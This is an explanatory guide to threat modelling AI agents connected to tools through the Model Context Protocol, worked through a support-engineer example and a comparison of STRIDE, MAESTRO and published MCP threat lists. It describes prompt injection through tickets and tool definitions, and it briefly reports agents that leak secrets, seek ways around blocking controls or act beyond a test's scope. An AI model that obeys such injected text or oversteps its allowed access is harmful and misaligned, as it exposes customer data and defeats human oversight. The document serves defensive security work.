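# Threat modelling for AI agents that use external tools: supply chain, runtime and code execution

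## How agents connect to tools, and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only takes in and produces text, so the agent needs a connector to turn the model's output into operations, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message, and to return the results. The usual connector is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for AI applications to find and call external tools and data sources. Threat modelling means working out what can go wrong with a system, preferably before anyone attacks it, and deciding what to do about it.

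For example, a support engineer's assistant might run on a laptop and connect to three tool servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent. The files server, which the engineer installed from a public package registry, opens and saves documents on the laptop. The ticket server belongs to an outside vendor and holds support tickets, which any customer can write. The company runs the database server, which can read and change customer records. The assistant can also write scripts and run them in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits the files, network and system functions a program can reach. This sandbox can reach all three servers.

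### One request, step by step

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant why the customer in the newest ticket cannot log in.

The official Model Context Protocol overview (2026) names the parts that handle such a request. The host is the AI application that runs the model and holds the connections to tool servers. Here, the host is the assistant. It creates one client for each of its three servers, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. The messages use JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling a named function in another program and returning the answer.

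The model needs a definition of each tool before it can use it. Each client requests a list of tools from its server, which returns a tool definition for each one: a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all three servers into one registry and makes the definitions available to the model. (A host with many servers can load definitions gradually.) The model therefore chooses a tool largely based on the description that the server supplies. A server's tools can change while the assistant is running. The server can then notify subscribed clients, which typically fetch the new list.

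To answer the engineer's question, the model produces a structured request instead of an ordinary reply. The request names a tool, such as the ticket server's search tool, and includes arguments that fit the tool's schema. Nothing has happened outside the host yet. The host intercepts the request and routes it to the right client, which sends it to the server.

A person can also step in at the host. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically, but it recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call. The protocol does not guarantee this. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) quotes the project's own admission that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol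 (MCP) Security* (2026), from an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM and Anthropic among others, adds that hosts generally let users turn off the prompt that asks them to confirm a call.

The ticket server runs the search and returns a tool result, which may contain text, images or other content. The host adds the result to the model's context, which is the material the model processes to produce its next output. Error messages are returned and added in the same way. The context now holds the engineer's question, the tool definitions and the ticket. The model uses these to produce its next request, perhaps a query to the database server about the account named in the ticket. The loop continues until the model answers the engineer without making another tool call.

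The account name in the database query came from a customer, not the engineer. The customer wrote it in a ticket, and two steps later it was an argument in a query against the company's records.

### Where servers run, and how the model calls them

A local server runs on the user's own machine, though a stranger may well have written it. The client starts it as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages without a network, over standard input and standard output, the text channels that an operating system gives to a program. In their draft page on this transport, the Model Context Protocol maintainers require one message per line and nothing else on the output channel. The server is a complete program, and the Coalition for Secure AI points out that it typically has the same user privileges as the host. Unless something restricts it, the files server can open any file the engineer can, regardless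 of what its tool definitions mention.

A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client connects to it over HTTP. It usually serves many clients, while a local server using standard input and output usually serves one. The HTTP transport supports standard web credentials, such as API keys and bearer tokens (strings that grant access to whoever presents them), and the Model Context Protocol project recommends obtaining tokens through OAuth, a standard for delegating access. Since the protocol's July 2026 revision, each request has included all the protocol information the server needs to process it. The vendor's ticket server cannot directly access the laptop's files, but anything the assistant sends it leaves the company, and the vendor can change the program without the engineer installing anything.

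The engineer's question was handled through direct tool calling, in which the model requests one tool call at a time and reads each result. Every intermediate result passes through the model's context, which is slow and expensive when the results are long. In exchange, the host has a clear point before each call to apply a rule or ask the engineer.

In code-execution mode, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and the program runs in a sandbox. If the engineer asks which of last month's 500 tickets came from customers with expired licences, the assistant can write one script that fetches the tickets, looks up each customer in the database and prints the matches. The model then reads a short list instead of several hundred individual results. The engineer may see only the script and its output unless the host checks each call as it leaves the sandbox. The Coalition for Secure AI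 insists on a sandbox for this code because a model's programs may contain bugs, vulnerabilities or hallucinations. How much the sandbox limits the damage depends on what it can access.

MCP is now routine in software development. In their July release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits have each passed a billion downloads in total. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a poor guide to how many agents are running or how many people rely on them. The NSA calls MCP the de facto standard and reports production use in business, finance, law and software development. Among related protocols, Agent2Agent connects agents to one another, and the Agent Client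 Protocol connects code editors to coding agents.

### The four questions

A threat model is a structured answer to four questions about a system. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives them in their current form:

- **"What are we working on?"** The answer is usually a diagram that shows the parts of the system and the data that flows between them.
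- **"What can go wrong?"** The team goes through the diagram and lists threats, often with the help of a method such as STRIDE or MAESTRO.
- **"What are we going to do about it?"** For each threat, the team decides whether to remove it, reduce it or live with it.
- **"Did we do a good job?"** The team tests its measures and checks that the diagram still matches the system.

The wording of the questions varies a little. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* asks whether the job was "good enough", which is probably the more realistic standard. An older version, in *How To Use This Book*, Packt's online extract from Shostack's book on threat modelling, starts with "What are you building?" The newer opening question suits agents better, because the team that sets up an agent may have built very little of it. The support engineer's assistant depends on a files server from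 a public registry and a ticket server that a vendor can change at any time, and both belong in the threat model.

An asset is anything worth protecting, such as the customer records, the documents on the laptop and the power to change a record. An attacker is anyone who might try to harm or misuse an asset, and a useful description of one covers what they want and what they can already do. A customer who can write a support ticket is a weak attacker by ordinary standards, with no password to the database and no access to the laptop, but they can put text into the model's context.

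A trust boundary is a point where data or execution passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Ticket text crosses one on its way from the vendor's server into the assistant. A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a threat. A database account with read-only permission prevents changes to records. A log of every query lets someone detect an improper query after it has run.

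### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to summarise a customer's ticket, and the customer has added a sentence asking the assistant to include other customers' details in its reply. The model receives the engineer's request and the customer's sentence in one context, where nothing reliably separates instructions from material to summarise. The Coalition for Secure AI traces the problem to this weak boundary between data and instructions, and concludes that the threat exists wherever untrusted input can reach the context.

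Researchers have demonstrated an attack very close to the ticket example. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a case involving an MCP server for the database service Supabase, in which text injected into support tickets could cause AI tools such as the code editor Cursor to expose private tables. Besides the model's response to the text, the coalition blames an excess of tools and privileges, without which the same text could have done much less damage.

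A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a computer's billing file because it records charges there. A user who has no permission to write to that file tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The user needs no stolen password, because the compiler already has permission and never checks whether the user does too.

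An assistant that acts on a malicious ticket is a confused deputy in this sense, because it can query the database and the customer cannot. Prompt injection lets the attacker direct the assistant, and the assistant's authority determines how much harm follows. A model without tools or private data that followed the ticket could do little worse than give the engineer a misleading answer.

### Why agents strain the method

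Threat modelling normally relies on conventional software following its code. If a web application checks that a user owns a record before displaying it, a reviewer can read that check and work out which requests it covers. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that existing frameworks, including several for AI risk, can handle complex systems with many components but assume that each component follows predefined logic. MCP puts a language model at the centre of security-critical decisions, and natural language influences what that model does.

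Whether to change a customer's record is one such decision. If the assistant has a write tool and the host doesn't ask for confirmation, the model's output determines the decision, rather than any line of code. That output depends on everything in the context, including a stranger's ticket. A reviewer can learn from the host's source code how a request reaches the database server, but not when the model will make one.

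Testing only partly fills the gap. The NSA gives the example of a travel assistant that may link a request to an earlier email about holiday plans, while another agent would treat the same request as new. An attacker can exploit this difference by planting material in advance that steers the agent towards an unsafe outcome. Even a hundred harmless test runs don't show how the model will handle a context that an attacker has partly written.

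The Coalition for Secure AI concludes that MCP requires a "fundamentally different threat model", which seems too strong given its own catalogue. Of the 34 threats it sorts by type, it classes 7 as specific to MCP, 8 as known threats that MCP changes or amplifies, and 19 as conventional security problems. Hosts, clients, servers and sandboxes are still programs, and reviewers can inspect their code if the owner makes it available. A component that responds to persuasion is not entirely new either, since security teams have long had to plan for employees who believe a convincing email.

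The assumptions about the model have to change. The cautious assumption is that once untrusted text has reached the context, the model may request any call that its tools allow, with any arguments. The most important controls then belong in the software around the model. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly advises that tools should not rely on the model to validate inputs or enforce limits, because attackers can manipulate even capable models and someone may later swap in a weaker one. For the engineer's assistant, removing write permission from the database account is a strong control, whereas a standing instruction never to alter records without asking is a weak one. A reviewer can verify that the permission is gone without knowing anything about the model, but removing it also stops the assistant from making updates that the engineer wants.

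## Drawing the system, its trust boundaries and its attackers

Answering "What are we working on?" requires a drawing of the system and a list of what it has to protect. For an agent, the drawing should show every route by which text reaches the model and every action the model's output can trigger, including the parts of the system that somebody else built.

### The example agent and its assets

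The support engineer's assistant has six parts: the host, the model, three tool servers and the sandbox. The host, the files server and the sandbox run on the laptop. The model runs on its provider's computers, so the host sends the whole context over the internet whenever it needs an output. The files server can list, read and save files. The ticket server can search tickets and send replies, which go straight to the customer. The database server has one tool for reading customer records and another for changing them.

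The company has four main assets to protect:

- **Source code.** The engineer keeps a copy of the company's product on the laptop to investigate bugs.
- **Customer data.** Most of it is in the database, but customers also paste logs and personal details into tickets.
- **Credentials.** These include the token for the ticket server, the database password and the engineer's login keys for other systems. Some sit in ordinary files that the files server can open.
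- **The power to write to the database.** Someone who uses it once could change the email address on a customer's account and then reset the password.

The ability to write is easy to leave off the list because an attacker can't steal a copy of it. A fuller list would also include the account billed for the model. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "denial of wallet" as a threat, in which an attacker triggers so many calls that the owner gets an unexpected bill.

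### The data flows

In the table below, the fourth column lists everyone who can put text into a flow, even indirectly, and the last column lists what that text could trigger.

| From | To | What passes | Who can write it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Host | Requests and approvals | The engineer; the author of anything the engineer pastes in | Any tool call the host allows |
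| Each tool server | Model, through the host | Tool definitions | The package's maintainer (files), the vendor (tickets), company developers (database) | The choice of tool and arguments, on any server |
| Files server | Model, through the host | File contents, error messages | Anyone whose file is on the laptop; the package's maintainer | The model's next request or answer |
| Ticket server | Model, through the host | Tickets, error messages | Any customer; the vendor | The model's next request or answer |
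| Database server | Model, through the host | Customer records, error messages | Company staff; customers who fill in their own details | The model's next request or answer |
| Host | Model provider | The whole context | Everyone whose text is in it | Exposure of company data to the provider |
| Model | Host | Tool requests, scripts, answers | In effect, anyone whose text is in the context | Tool calls, script runs, decisions by the engineer |
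| Host | Files server | File paths, text to save | The model | Reading or overwriting any file the engineer can open |
| Host | Ticket server | Searches, replies | The model | A message to someone outside the company |
| Host | Database server | Queries, updates | The model | Disclosure or alteration of customer records |
| Host | Sandbox | Scripts | The model | Calls to all three servers |
| Sandbox | Tool servers | Tool calls | The script; the author of any text it copies into an argument | Anything the three servers can do, many times over |
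| Sandbox | Model, through the host | Script output | The script; the author of any text it prints | The model's next request or answer |

The fourth column takes the most thought. As *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out, anyone who can write text into a field that the model reads can influence its decisions without altering any code. This often includes people other than the sender of the flow. For example, a company's database may send the model a name and address that a customer typed in when signing up.

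The ticket row names the vendor as well as the customer because the host can't distinguish a ticket written by a customer from one made up by the vendor's server. According to *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a host receives only a server's structured response, not its internal logic, and by default admits that response into the context as trusted.

Following the rows in sequence reveals paths that no single arrow shows. In one path, a customer's ticket enters the context, the model requests a database query, the records enter the same context, and the model sends a reply that leaves the company. The ticket server and the database server have no connection to each other, but the NSA warns that a client can still share information between servers that aren't directly connected. A firewall between the vendor and the database would not help, because the assistant has legitimate access to both.

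### Where the trust boundaries go

*Trust Boundaries*, an undated analysis of MCP, identifies five boundaries: between the user and the host, between the host and each tool server, between the host and the model service, between a server and the systems behind it, and between components inside a server. All five exist in the example. The fourth separates the database server, a program that accepts tool calls, from the database, which has its own accounts and permissions. A read-only account would take effect at this boundary.

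Some drawings also need a box for an authorization server, the component that issues access tokens. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) includes one. For the support engineer's assistant, the authorization server is the vendor's login service. The engineer uses it only when signing in, so a drawing based on a typical request would leave out both the service and the token it sends to the laptop.

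The NSA recommends placing agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls. It also recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next stage, even when it comes from a component the organisation has vetted. Following this advice strictly puts a boundary on almost every row of the table, which is a sound default but gives a small team little idea where to begin. A practical starting point is any path from a writer the company barely knows to an action the company can't easily undo. In the example, the path from a customer's ticket to the database's write tool comes first.

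### Three questions for each server

The Coalition for Secure AI names three factors that determine how much trust a server deserves: where its code came from, where it runs and what it can reach. The answers for the example are:

| Server | Who wrote the code? | Where does it run? | What can it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | An open-source maintainer whom the company has never met | On the laptop | Any file the engineer can open, and the internet |
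| Ticket | The vendor | In the vendor's cloud | The tickets, and whatever the assistant sends it |
| Database | The company's own developers | On the company's network | Customer records, to read and to change |

A server's closeness to the engineer is a poor guide to how safe it is. The files server is the closest of the three, yet the company knows least about its author, and it can access most of the laptop. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) relays a warning that calling both local programs and remote services "MCP servers" leads people to misjudge their privileges. The database server has the most trustworthy author, but a mistake in it could do more damage than one in the ticket server.

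The last column should record what the server process can reach, which may be far more than its tool definitions offer. The second column should include a version number and a date, because a server's behaviour may change after an audit. *MCPThreatHive* notes that MCP does not require signing or version pinning for tool definitions.

### Deployment patterns, and moving the files server

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts deployments into three patterns. In an all-local deployment, the client and server run on the same machine. In a single-tenant deployment, the client connects over HTTP to a hosted server that serves one organisation. In a multi-tenant deployment, clients from several organisations share a server. The example agent contains all three. The files server is local, the company hosts the database server for itself, and the vendor's ticket server also serves many other companies.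 Teams with such a mixture should assign a pattern to each connection rather than to the whole agent.

The boundaries depend on the pattern, as moving the files server shows. On the laptop, the server's security depends entirely on the laptop's, so malware, a bad package or theft of the laptop could compromise it. The coalition considers this pattern suitable for development and personal use, but warns that its lack of isolation may be inadequate for production systems with sensitive data. It strongly recommends that local servers communicate through standard input and output, because one that uses HTTP may be open to DNS rebinding, an attack in which a web page tricks the browser into sending requests to a program on the same machine.

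*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) places a local server that uses standard input and output inside the same trust boundary as the host. This fairly describes what the operating system enforces, since by default nothing separates the two programs, but it overstates how much trust a stranger's package deserves. The drawing should therefore put a boundary around the files server and mark it as unenforced until the team runs the server in its own sandbox.

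Suppose the company now moves the files server to its own cloud account so that the whole support team can use it. The package's code can no longer open the engineer's login keys, but it can reach the cloud storage and anything else the account permits. On the laptop, only the host exchanged messages with the server. After the move, anyone who can reach the server's network address can try to connect. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* explains that a server on HTTP needs the same authentication, access control and transport security as a conventional web application.

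The data-flow table also needs rows for the files that the engineer copies to the cloud, the token that the host presents to the server, and the traffic between the server and its storage. The source code now exists in two places, and the laptop holds one more credential, which the coalition advises keeping in the operating system's keychain or a secrets manager.

If the company buys a hosted files service instead, the deployment follows the multi-tenant pattern. The provider now controls the program, and the boundary between the company's files and those of other tenants lies inside a server that the company can't inspect. The coalition recommends using a server run by whoever provides the underlying service, such as GitHub's own server for access to GitHub, which avoids giving another party access to the data.

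Neither move changes what happens when the model reads a file, so text that could mislead the model when stored on the laptop could also mislead it when stored in the cloud.

### The attackers

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan's *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes three types of adversary: outsiders who inject content, people who control the supply chain, and agents that do harm unintentionally. Remote connections add two more, network attackers and other tenants of the same service.

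A content injector can write something that the agent will read, such as a support ticket, an email, a calendar event or a comment on code. This attacker can't contact the agent directly or change its settings, but knows how agents respond to instructions in text. The attacker wants to extract data, alter data or settings, or use the agent to get into systems that the attacker can't reach directly. In the example, any customer could be a content injector, and so could the author of any document that the engineer downloads.

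A supply-chain attacker controls a tool server, either by publishing a harmful one or taking over one that people already trust. Errico and colleagues list persistent access, credentials and influence over the agent's behaviour among this attacker's goals. They also say that supply-chain attackers, unlike content injectors, can execute code. This is true of the files server's maintainer, who can run code on the engineer's laptop, but it applies less directly to the ticket vendor, whose program stays in the vendor's cloud. A dishonest vendor controls the ticket server's definitions and results and receives everything the assistant sends to it, but starts with no code on the laptop, so the threat model should list the vendor and the maintainer separately.

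Gaire and colleagues add the insider, who misuses legitimate access to an agent or server to reach confidential data. If the database server has wider permissions than its users, an engineer whose own account shows only a few customers' records might use the assistant to look up the rest.

An agent can do harm unintentionally, without an attacker. It starts with access to every connected tool and all the data behind them, and its goal is to finish its task. Errico and colleagues describe agents that expose secrets while debugging, choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or look for ways around controls that block them. The support engineer's assistant might find a password in a configuration file while investigating a login problem and include it in its reply to the customer. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that attacked targets outside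 the intended scope of a security test, but such tests are a poor guide to how often a support assistant would act outside its own scope.

Errico and colleagues separate this category from software bugs, which contradict the program's logic, and from misconfigurations, which expose capabilities that operators didn't intend to grant. The second distinction is hard to apply in practice. After the password leaked, one reviewer could blame the agent's judgement and another whoever let the files server open that folder. Threat modellers don't have to settle this disagreement, because restricting the folder would help in either case.

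A network attacker sits between the client and a remote server, or can reach a server that accepts connections from strangers. The attacker wants to read data and tokens in transit, alter messages, or use the tools directly. The NSA warns that servers in development are sometimes reachable on local or public networks without authentication. Errico and colleagues cite research by the company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. For the example agent, this attacker belongs on the connections to the ticket server, the database server and the model provider. The files server has no network connection to intercept as long as it communicates through standard input and output.

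The other tenant is another organisation that uses the vendor's ticket server. It starts with a valid account and full control over its own tickets and requests. It wants other customers' data, but may also receive it without trying. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a May 2025 flaw in the AI features of Asana, a work-management company, that let data cross between organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. The support engineer's company can't fix a flaw like that, so it mainly has to decide what to put in the tickets.

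### Common mistakes in the drawing

Designers often make the mistake of drawing the model as a trusted component, inside the same boundary as the host. The usual sign is a control that consists only of an instruction to the model, such as "never reveal another customer's data". A model can't reliably separate instructions from data, so *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the example agent, that means assuming any customer could use the database's write tool directly.

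The security firm NCC Group published similar advice well before MCP existed. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) recommends treating language models as potential threat actors and denying them any asset that a threat actor shouldn't have. Another NCC Group article goes further, stating that there is no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and still trust its output.

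Followed literally, nccdavid's rule would stop the assistant from reading tickets and customer records together, which is most of its job. The rule works better as a way to label the drawing, with the model given no more trust than the least trusted text in its context. The team can then see how much access it is effectively giving to strangers and decide whether the work justifies that access.

Drawings often leave tool definitions out of the data flows, typically showing only requests going out to the servers and results coming back. Definitions need their own arrows because one server's definitions can affect how the model uses another server. For example, the model may read the files server's definitions while deciding how to use the database.

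The host may not check these definitions either. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* reports that five of the seven MCP clients tested had no static validation, meaning that they did not inspect a definition's text for malicious instructions before passing it to the model. The sample is small and developers update these products often, but the MCP specification doesn't require clients to validate definitions. Until a team has checked its own client, it should assume that the client doesn't validate them.

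User approval is a control on the trust boundary between the engineer and the host, but teams also mistake it for a boundary itself. A sign of this mistake is that a team marks a threat as solved because "the user confirms each call", even though the control can fail. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary defence against agentic risks, and often the only one, so its weaknesses matter. The same study of seven clients found that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline required horizontal scrolling to show long values in full, so an engineer could approve a call without seeing the part that mattered. Frequent prompts make this more likely, because people get used to clicking "yes".

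Code-execution mode weakens approval further, because an engineer who approves a script may be approving hundreds of calls whose arguments depend on tickets that nobody has read yet. To find out how much a design depends on approval, the team can redraw it without the approval prompts and check which controls remain between the model and each asset. In the example, only the permissions on the database account would remain between a customer's ticket and the write tool.

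## Choosing a method for listing the threats

Once a team has a drawing of the system, it needs a way to answer "What can go wrong?" that doesn't depend on which attacks its members remember. The published methods differ mainly in what the analyst examines, which is each element of the drawing in STRIDE and each layer of an AI system in MAESTRO. Several newer lists collect known attacks on MCP, and one proposal pairs the text an agent reads with the actions it can take.

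### Six questions about each element

STRIDE is the oldest of these methods. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which undermines a property that a secure system should have. An analyst takes one element at a time and asks how each kind of threat could affect it, as in these questions about the vendor's ticket server:

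| Kind of threat | Property at stake | A question about the ticket server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Could another program pose as the vendor's server? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Could someone alter a ticket on its way to the laptop? |
| Repudiation | Accountability | Could the vendor deny having changed a tool definition? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Could another tenant read the company's tickets? |
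| Denial of service | Availability | Could a flood of tickets make the search tool unusable? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Could a customer do something reserved for support staff? |

Analysts often skip some of the questions, depending on the type of element. They usually ask all six about a process, but for a data flow they ask only about tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

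*Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The support engineer's assistant, for example, runs as a program, holds tickets in its context, carries text from one server to another and decides what to do next. An analyst who labels it only as a process may overlook the customer's text it carries to the database. To avoid this, the analyst can draw the host as a process, the context as a data store and the model as an actor, then ask the questions about each.

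STRIDE's categories can cover most threats to an agent, but they do little to help an analyst think of threats they haven't already heard of. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, objects that STRIDE lacks the scope for threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. This is only partly fair, because data poisoning is a form of tampering, and a customer who uses the assistant's access to the database has elevated their privileges.

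### Seven layers of an AI system

Huang proposes MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) to provide those hints. It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each:

| Layer | In the example | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's model | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Tickets, files and customer records | Tampering with stored data |
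| 3. Agent frameworks | The libraries that the host uses | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The laptop, the company's network and the vendor's cloud | Movement from one compromised system to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log of tool calls | Sensitive data in logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permissions and approval prompts | Evasion of an AI security tool |
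| 7. Agent ecosystem | The engineer, and the work the assistant does with its tools | Misuse of a tool |

The team first assigns the system's components to layers and goes through the threats for each layer. It then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a container in layer 4 and plants false data in layer 2, which corrupts the next version of the model in layer 1. Finally, the team assesses each threat's likelihood and impact, plans measures against it, puts them in place and monitors the system.

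The layers make a team consider parts it might take for granted, such as its monitoring. But the lists contain about 50 threats, many of which don't concern a company that buys access to a model. The support company can do little about theft of the model or corruption of its training data, which are mainly the provider's problems. The threats in layer 6 assume that the organisation also uses AI agents as security tools.

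Prompt injection, the main threat from a customer's ticket, isn't named in any of the seven lists. The closest entries are tool misuse and goal manipulation in layer 7. Huang names prompt injection only in a separate discussion of conversational agents. An analyst who works only from the layers could therefore record the harm without recording its usual cause.

Researchers have used the seven layers for several kinds of system. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied them to a prototype agent that monitors networks. Narajala and Habler (2025) applied them to MCP, and other researchers used them to identify sixteen classes of attack on code execution.

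### Lists of known threats to MCP

A list of known threats is easier to use than a set of general questions, because the analyst only has to recognise threats rather than think of them. The Coalition for Secure AI groups its 34 threats into twelve categories. The first eight cover identity and access control, input handling, protection of data and code, and networks, with two categories for each. The last four cover misplaced trust, resource limits, the supply chain and logging.

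The same threats also fall into the coalition's three tiers. Tool poisoning, which is prompt injection placed in a tool definition, is specific to MCP. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts they approve, is a known threat that takes a new form in MCP. Stolen credentials are a conventional threat. The tiers help a team divide the work, since its existing security staff probably know how to handle most of the conventional threats.

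The borders between tiers are debatable. The coalition counts lookalike names for servers and tools as specific to MCP, although public package registries had the same problem long before MCP. The coalition's links from each category to a group of controls are probably more useful than the tiers. A team that recognises command injection, for example, can go straight to advice on checking inputs and isolating the server.

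*MCP-38* (2026) provides a more detailed list. Shen, Toyoda and Leung asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust in each part of the protocol. They compared the results with existing frameworks, then kept the 38 threats that had been demonstrated in a laboratory or a real system. These fall into five groups by the kind of fix they need. Each threat has examples, attack scenarios, suggested controls and a mapping to STRIDE.

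The extra detail helps when similar attacks need different checks. Shen and colleagues distinguish a harmful instruction in a tool's main description from one in the description of a single argument. A reviewer who reads only the main description would miss the second kind. But the list requires evidence of a successful attack, so a team that relies on it alone won't look for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

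OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, from a non-profit foundation for software security, is the shortest of the three lists. Its entries carry 2025 labels, but it is still in beta and pilot testing, with a final release to follow. The ten risks are:

1. Poorly managed tokens and exposed secrets
2. Permissions that grow over time
3. Tool poisoning
4. Supply-chain attacks and tampering with dependencies
5. Command injection
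6. Prompt injection
7. Weak authentication and authorization
8. Missing logs and monitoring
9. Shadow servers, which people run without the organisation's approval
10. Context that exposes one task's or user's information to another

A team can check a drawing against ten items in one meeting, but such a short list leaves out detail. For example, denial of service doesn't have its own entry, although a runaway script could easily overload the support company's database.

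### Tracing text to the actions it can reach

Gaire and colleagues argue for a single threat model that links the context available to the model with the privileges it can use. Either can look harmless alone. The search tool on the ticket server only reads tickets, and the database server's write tool accepts calls only from the company's own assistant. When both tools are available in one task, a customer's text can lead to a change in the database. They call this cross-primitive escalation, in which an attacker uses a route for reading data to trigger an action.

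To apply the idea, a team can list the agent's usual tasks and write down, for each one, the least trusted text that could be in the context and the most damaging action available at the same time. When the assistant investigates a failed login, the text is a customer's ticket and the action is a change to any customer's record. When it tidies a document that the engineer wrote, with only the files server connected, the text is the engineer's own and the action is overwriting a file. The login task needs attention first. Most login investigations don't need the write tool, so one possible control is to withhold it from those that don't.

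This exercise takes a lot of work in large systems. Ten sources of untrusted text and twenty powerful tools make 200 pairs, and some attacks need more than one tool. It is also little help with problems outside the model's context, such as a weak password on the database.

Gaire and colleagues also cover harm that involves no attacker. For example, a model might invent a value for a tool's argument and send private data to a public log. They treat such errors as safety failures and attacks as security failures, but argue that each can cause the other. A team that asks only what an attacker might do could miss errors such as the assistant updating the wrong customer's record.

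### The write tool under three methods

Suppose the database server's write tool takes a customer number, the name of a field and a new value. The tool can change any field for any customer, and the host asks the engineer to confirm each call. The table below matches eleven threats to the nearest entry in each method. "None" means the analyst would have to think of the threat without help.

| Threat to the write tool | STRIDE | MAESTRO | Coalition for Secure AI |
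|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket leads the model to change a customer's email address | Elevation of privilege, if the analyst asks who is behind the call | Tool misuse (layer 7) | Prompt injection |
| A stranger calls the server directly | Spoofing | Agent impersonation (layer 7) | Identity spoofing |
| An argument contains database commands, which the server runs | Tampering | Input validation attack (layer 3) | Command injection |
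| Another server's tool definition steers the model to the write tool | None | Inaccurate capability description (layer 7), a loose match | Tool poisoning |
| The engineer approves a harmful update without reading it | None | None | Approval fatigue |
| The log doesn't show who caused an update | Repudiation | Repudiation (layer 7) | Lack of observability |
| A false value in a record misleads the model in a later task | Tampering, but not the later effect | Data tampering (layer 2) | Resource content poisoning |
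| A script sends thousands of updates and the database stops responding | Denial of service | Denial of service on data infrastructure (layer 2) | Resource exhaustion |
| An error message reveals another customer's details | Information disclosure | Data leakage between layers | Inadequate data protection |
| The model updates the wrong customer by mistake | None | None | Overreliance on the model |
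| An attacker changes an email address, then resets the password and takes over the account | None | None | None |

STRIDE covers the conventional threats well. It is weakest on the first row, because the call comes from a legitimate program with a valid password and nothing looks wrong at the write tool. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a similar failure in a STRIDE-based scanner, which flagged a database query but missed that the query's parameters came from a model's tool call. This is weak evidence against STRIDE in general, since it is the developers' own account and one of them created MAESTRO, but it shows how an analyst could examine a query carefully without asking where its values came from.

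The distinction affects the fix. A standard defence against command injection is a prepared statement, a fixed database command that treats each argument only as data. This would remove the threat in the third row but not the one in the first, because the attacker only needs a valid email address. The coalition warns that developers wrongly assume a model makes input safe by processing it. It also prefers narrow tools to powerful ones, so the support company could replace the general write tool with one that extends a licence and can't change an email address.

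MAESTRO prompts the team to consider more of what happens to data after it is written, but it splits the tool across layers. The records belong in layer 2, the code that checks arguments in layer 3 and the misuse in layer 7, so the team has to combine the three layers to see the attack.

The coalition's list matches the most rows, partly because it is about MCP and the example is an MCP tool. MAESTRO would do better in a test based on threats to the model, since its first layer includes hidden triggers and corrupted training data. The coalition covers general model safety only where it affects security.

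None of the methods leads directly to the account takeover in the last row. To spot it, someone has to know that the company sends password resets to the address on file. Somebody on the accounts team surely knows this, and inviting that person to the meeting may help more than adding another list.

### Where the methods fall short

The entries in long lists overlap. Under the coalition's definitions, an instruction hidden in a ticket is both prompt injection and resource content poisoning, and 9 of the coalition's 34 threats appear in more than one category. Shen and colleagues also list both threats, but they map prompt injection to information disclosure and resource content poisoning to tampering, and put them in groups with different remedies. OWASP includes the outputs of compromised tools under tool poisoning, so the same instruction could fit there too if the ticket server were compromised.

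Two analysts could record the same attack under different categories, so the number of threats listed is a poor measure of how thoroughly a team has worked. It helps to write each threat as a sentence that identifies the attacker, the route and the harm, such as "A customer uses a ticket to make the assistant change another customer's email address." The category can then serve as a label for the threat.

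The lists also don't rank threats by which to fix first. The coalition's tiers sort threats by how new they are, which has little to do with how serious they are. Excessive permissions belong to the conventional tier, yet they determine how much damage a malicious ticket can do through the write tool. OWASP calls its ten risks the most critical but publishes no scores with them. MAESTRO includes a step for assessing likelihood and impact, but the team has to supply the estimates.

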